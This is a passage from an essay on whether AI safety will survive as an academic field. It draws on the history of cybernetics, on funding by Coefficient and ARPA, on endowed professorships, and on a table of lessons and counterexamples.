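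The analogy depends on what the other fields absorb. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of Mead and Gregory Bateson, complaining about what happened to cybernetics: "We chose marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding of the world". Something similar could happen to AI safety. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt methods that make a model follow instructions or avoid insulting customers. They have less reason to pay for research on failures that no customer has seen, or on whether they should build a system at all.

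AI safety could also join a different discipline. Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, recommends system safety, which engineers have applied to software-based systems for decades. System safety engineers look for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules. For example, a hospital with an accurate diagnostic model might still harm patients because nobody has time to check its warnings. System safety would preserve questions that machine learning might drop. But it developed around systems with known uses, and Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, a conclusion few AI safety researchers would accept.

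Supporters of absorption can argue that AI safety does not need to survive as a named field in universities to succeed. It exists to prevent harm, so its founders would have what they wanted if the harm never came. Cyberneticians could not make this argument. Wiener and his colleagues had wanted a new science, so the spread of their ideas was only a partial success. *The human face of cybernetics* judges that cybernetics failed both as a concept and as a project, even though engineers use feedback every day.

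Others object that departments would arrive too late to matter. A doctorate takes several years, and many people in the field expect AI to change the world before a student who starts now could finish one. Partly because of this view, Coefficient simplified the approval of some grants and increased its spending on technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Researchers are also trying to automate safety research, and if they succeed, the number of trained people might matter less. People were still the better judges in August 2026, since the best model in the TASTE study agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs.

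Berger's letter also contains the case for patience. He quotes a 1965 remark by J. C. R. Licklider, who had earlier funded AI at ARPA, that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. The $250,000 grant to MATS looked speculative in 2019, but a few years later MATS was training about a hundred people at a time. Berger wonders whether Licklider's remark will stay true as AI speeds up. Nobody knows, so it makes sense to fund some slow institutions as well as fast ones. Professorships would waste a small part of donors' money if advanced AI arrives soon, but over twenty years the professors would train several generations of students.

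### Lessons and counterexamples

The history of cybernetics suggests several lessons for AI safety, but it also contains a counterexample to each one.

| Proposed lesson | Case that supports it | Case that tells against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train newcomers | The Macy conferences invited established scholars and left no students | The Ratio Club included doctoral students, who became professors of other subjects |
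| Find several patrons | The BCL lost its main support when the Air Force dissolved one office | Symbolic AI flourished mainly on ARPA's money |
| Secure permanent posts | The institute in Tübingen replaced its founder and is still open | The institute at Michigan also replaced its founder, but gave up general systems research |
| Join an established profession | Soviet faculties taught programming and kept their students | Reading taught engineering and still closed its degree |
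| Agree on what the field is about | The Macy members never settled how to judge psychoanalysis | The American Society for Cybernetics agreed to concentrate on one subject in 1987 and shrank to about a hundred members |
| Avoid relying on one leader | Nobody replaced von Foerster at Illinois | General systems theory had several leaders and gained few departments |

The advice about patrons may be the easiest to misread, because the number of patrons cannot explain why AI prospered and the BCL closed. ARPA dominated AI funding at least as much as the Air Force dominated the BCL's. But ARPA's money helped build computer science departments that kept the professors on their payrolls, whereas the Air Force's grants paid only for projects.

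If the same holds for AI safety, Coefficient's share of the money matters less than what the money buys. A grant that pays ten researchers for two years leaves nothing behind unless someone renews it. An endowed professorship in a computer science department would outlast the donor, and its holder could supervise doctoral students who want to work on safety. The Michigan case shows the weakness of this plan, because the department would choose the next professor and might prefer someone who works on something else.
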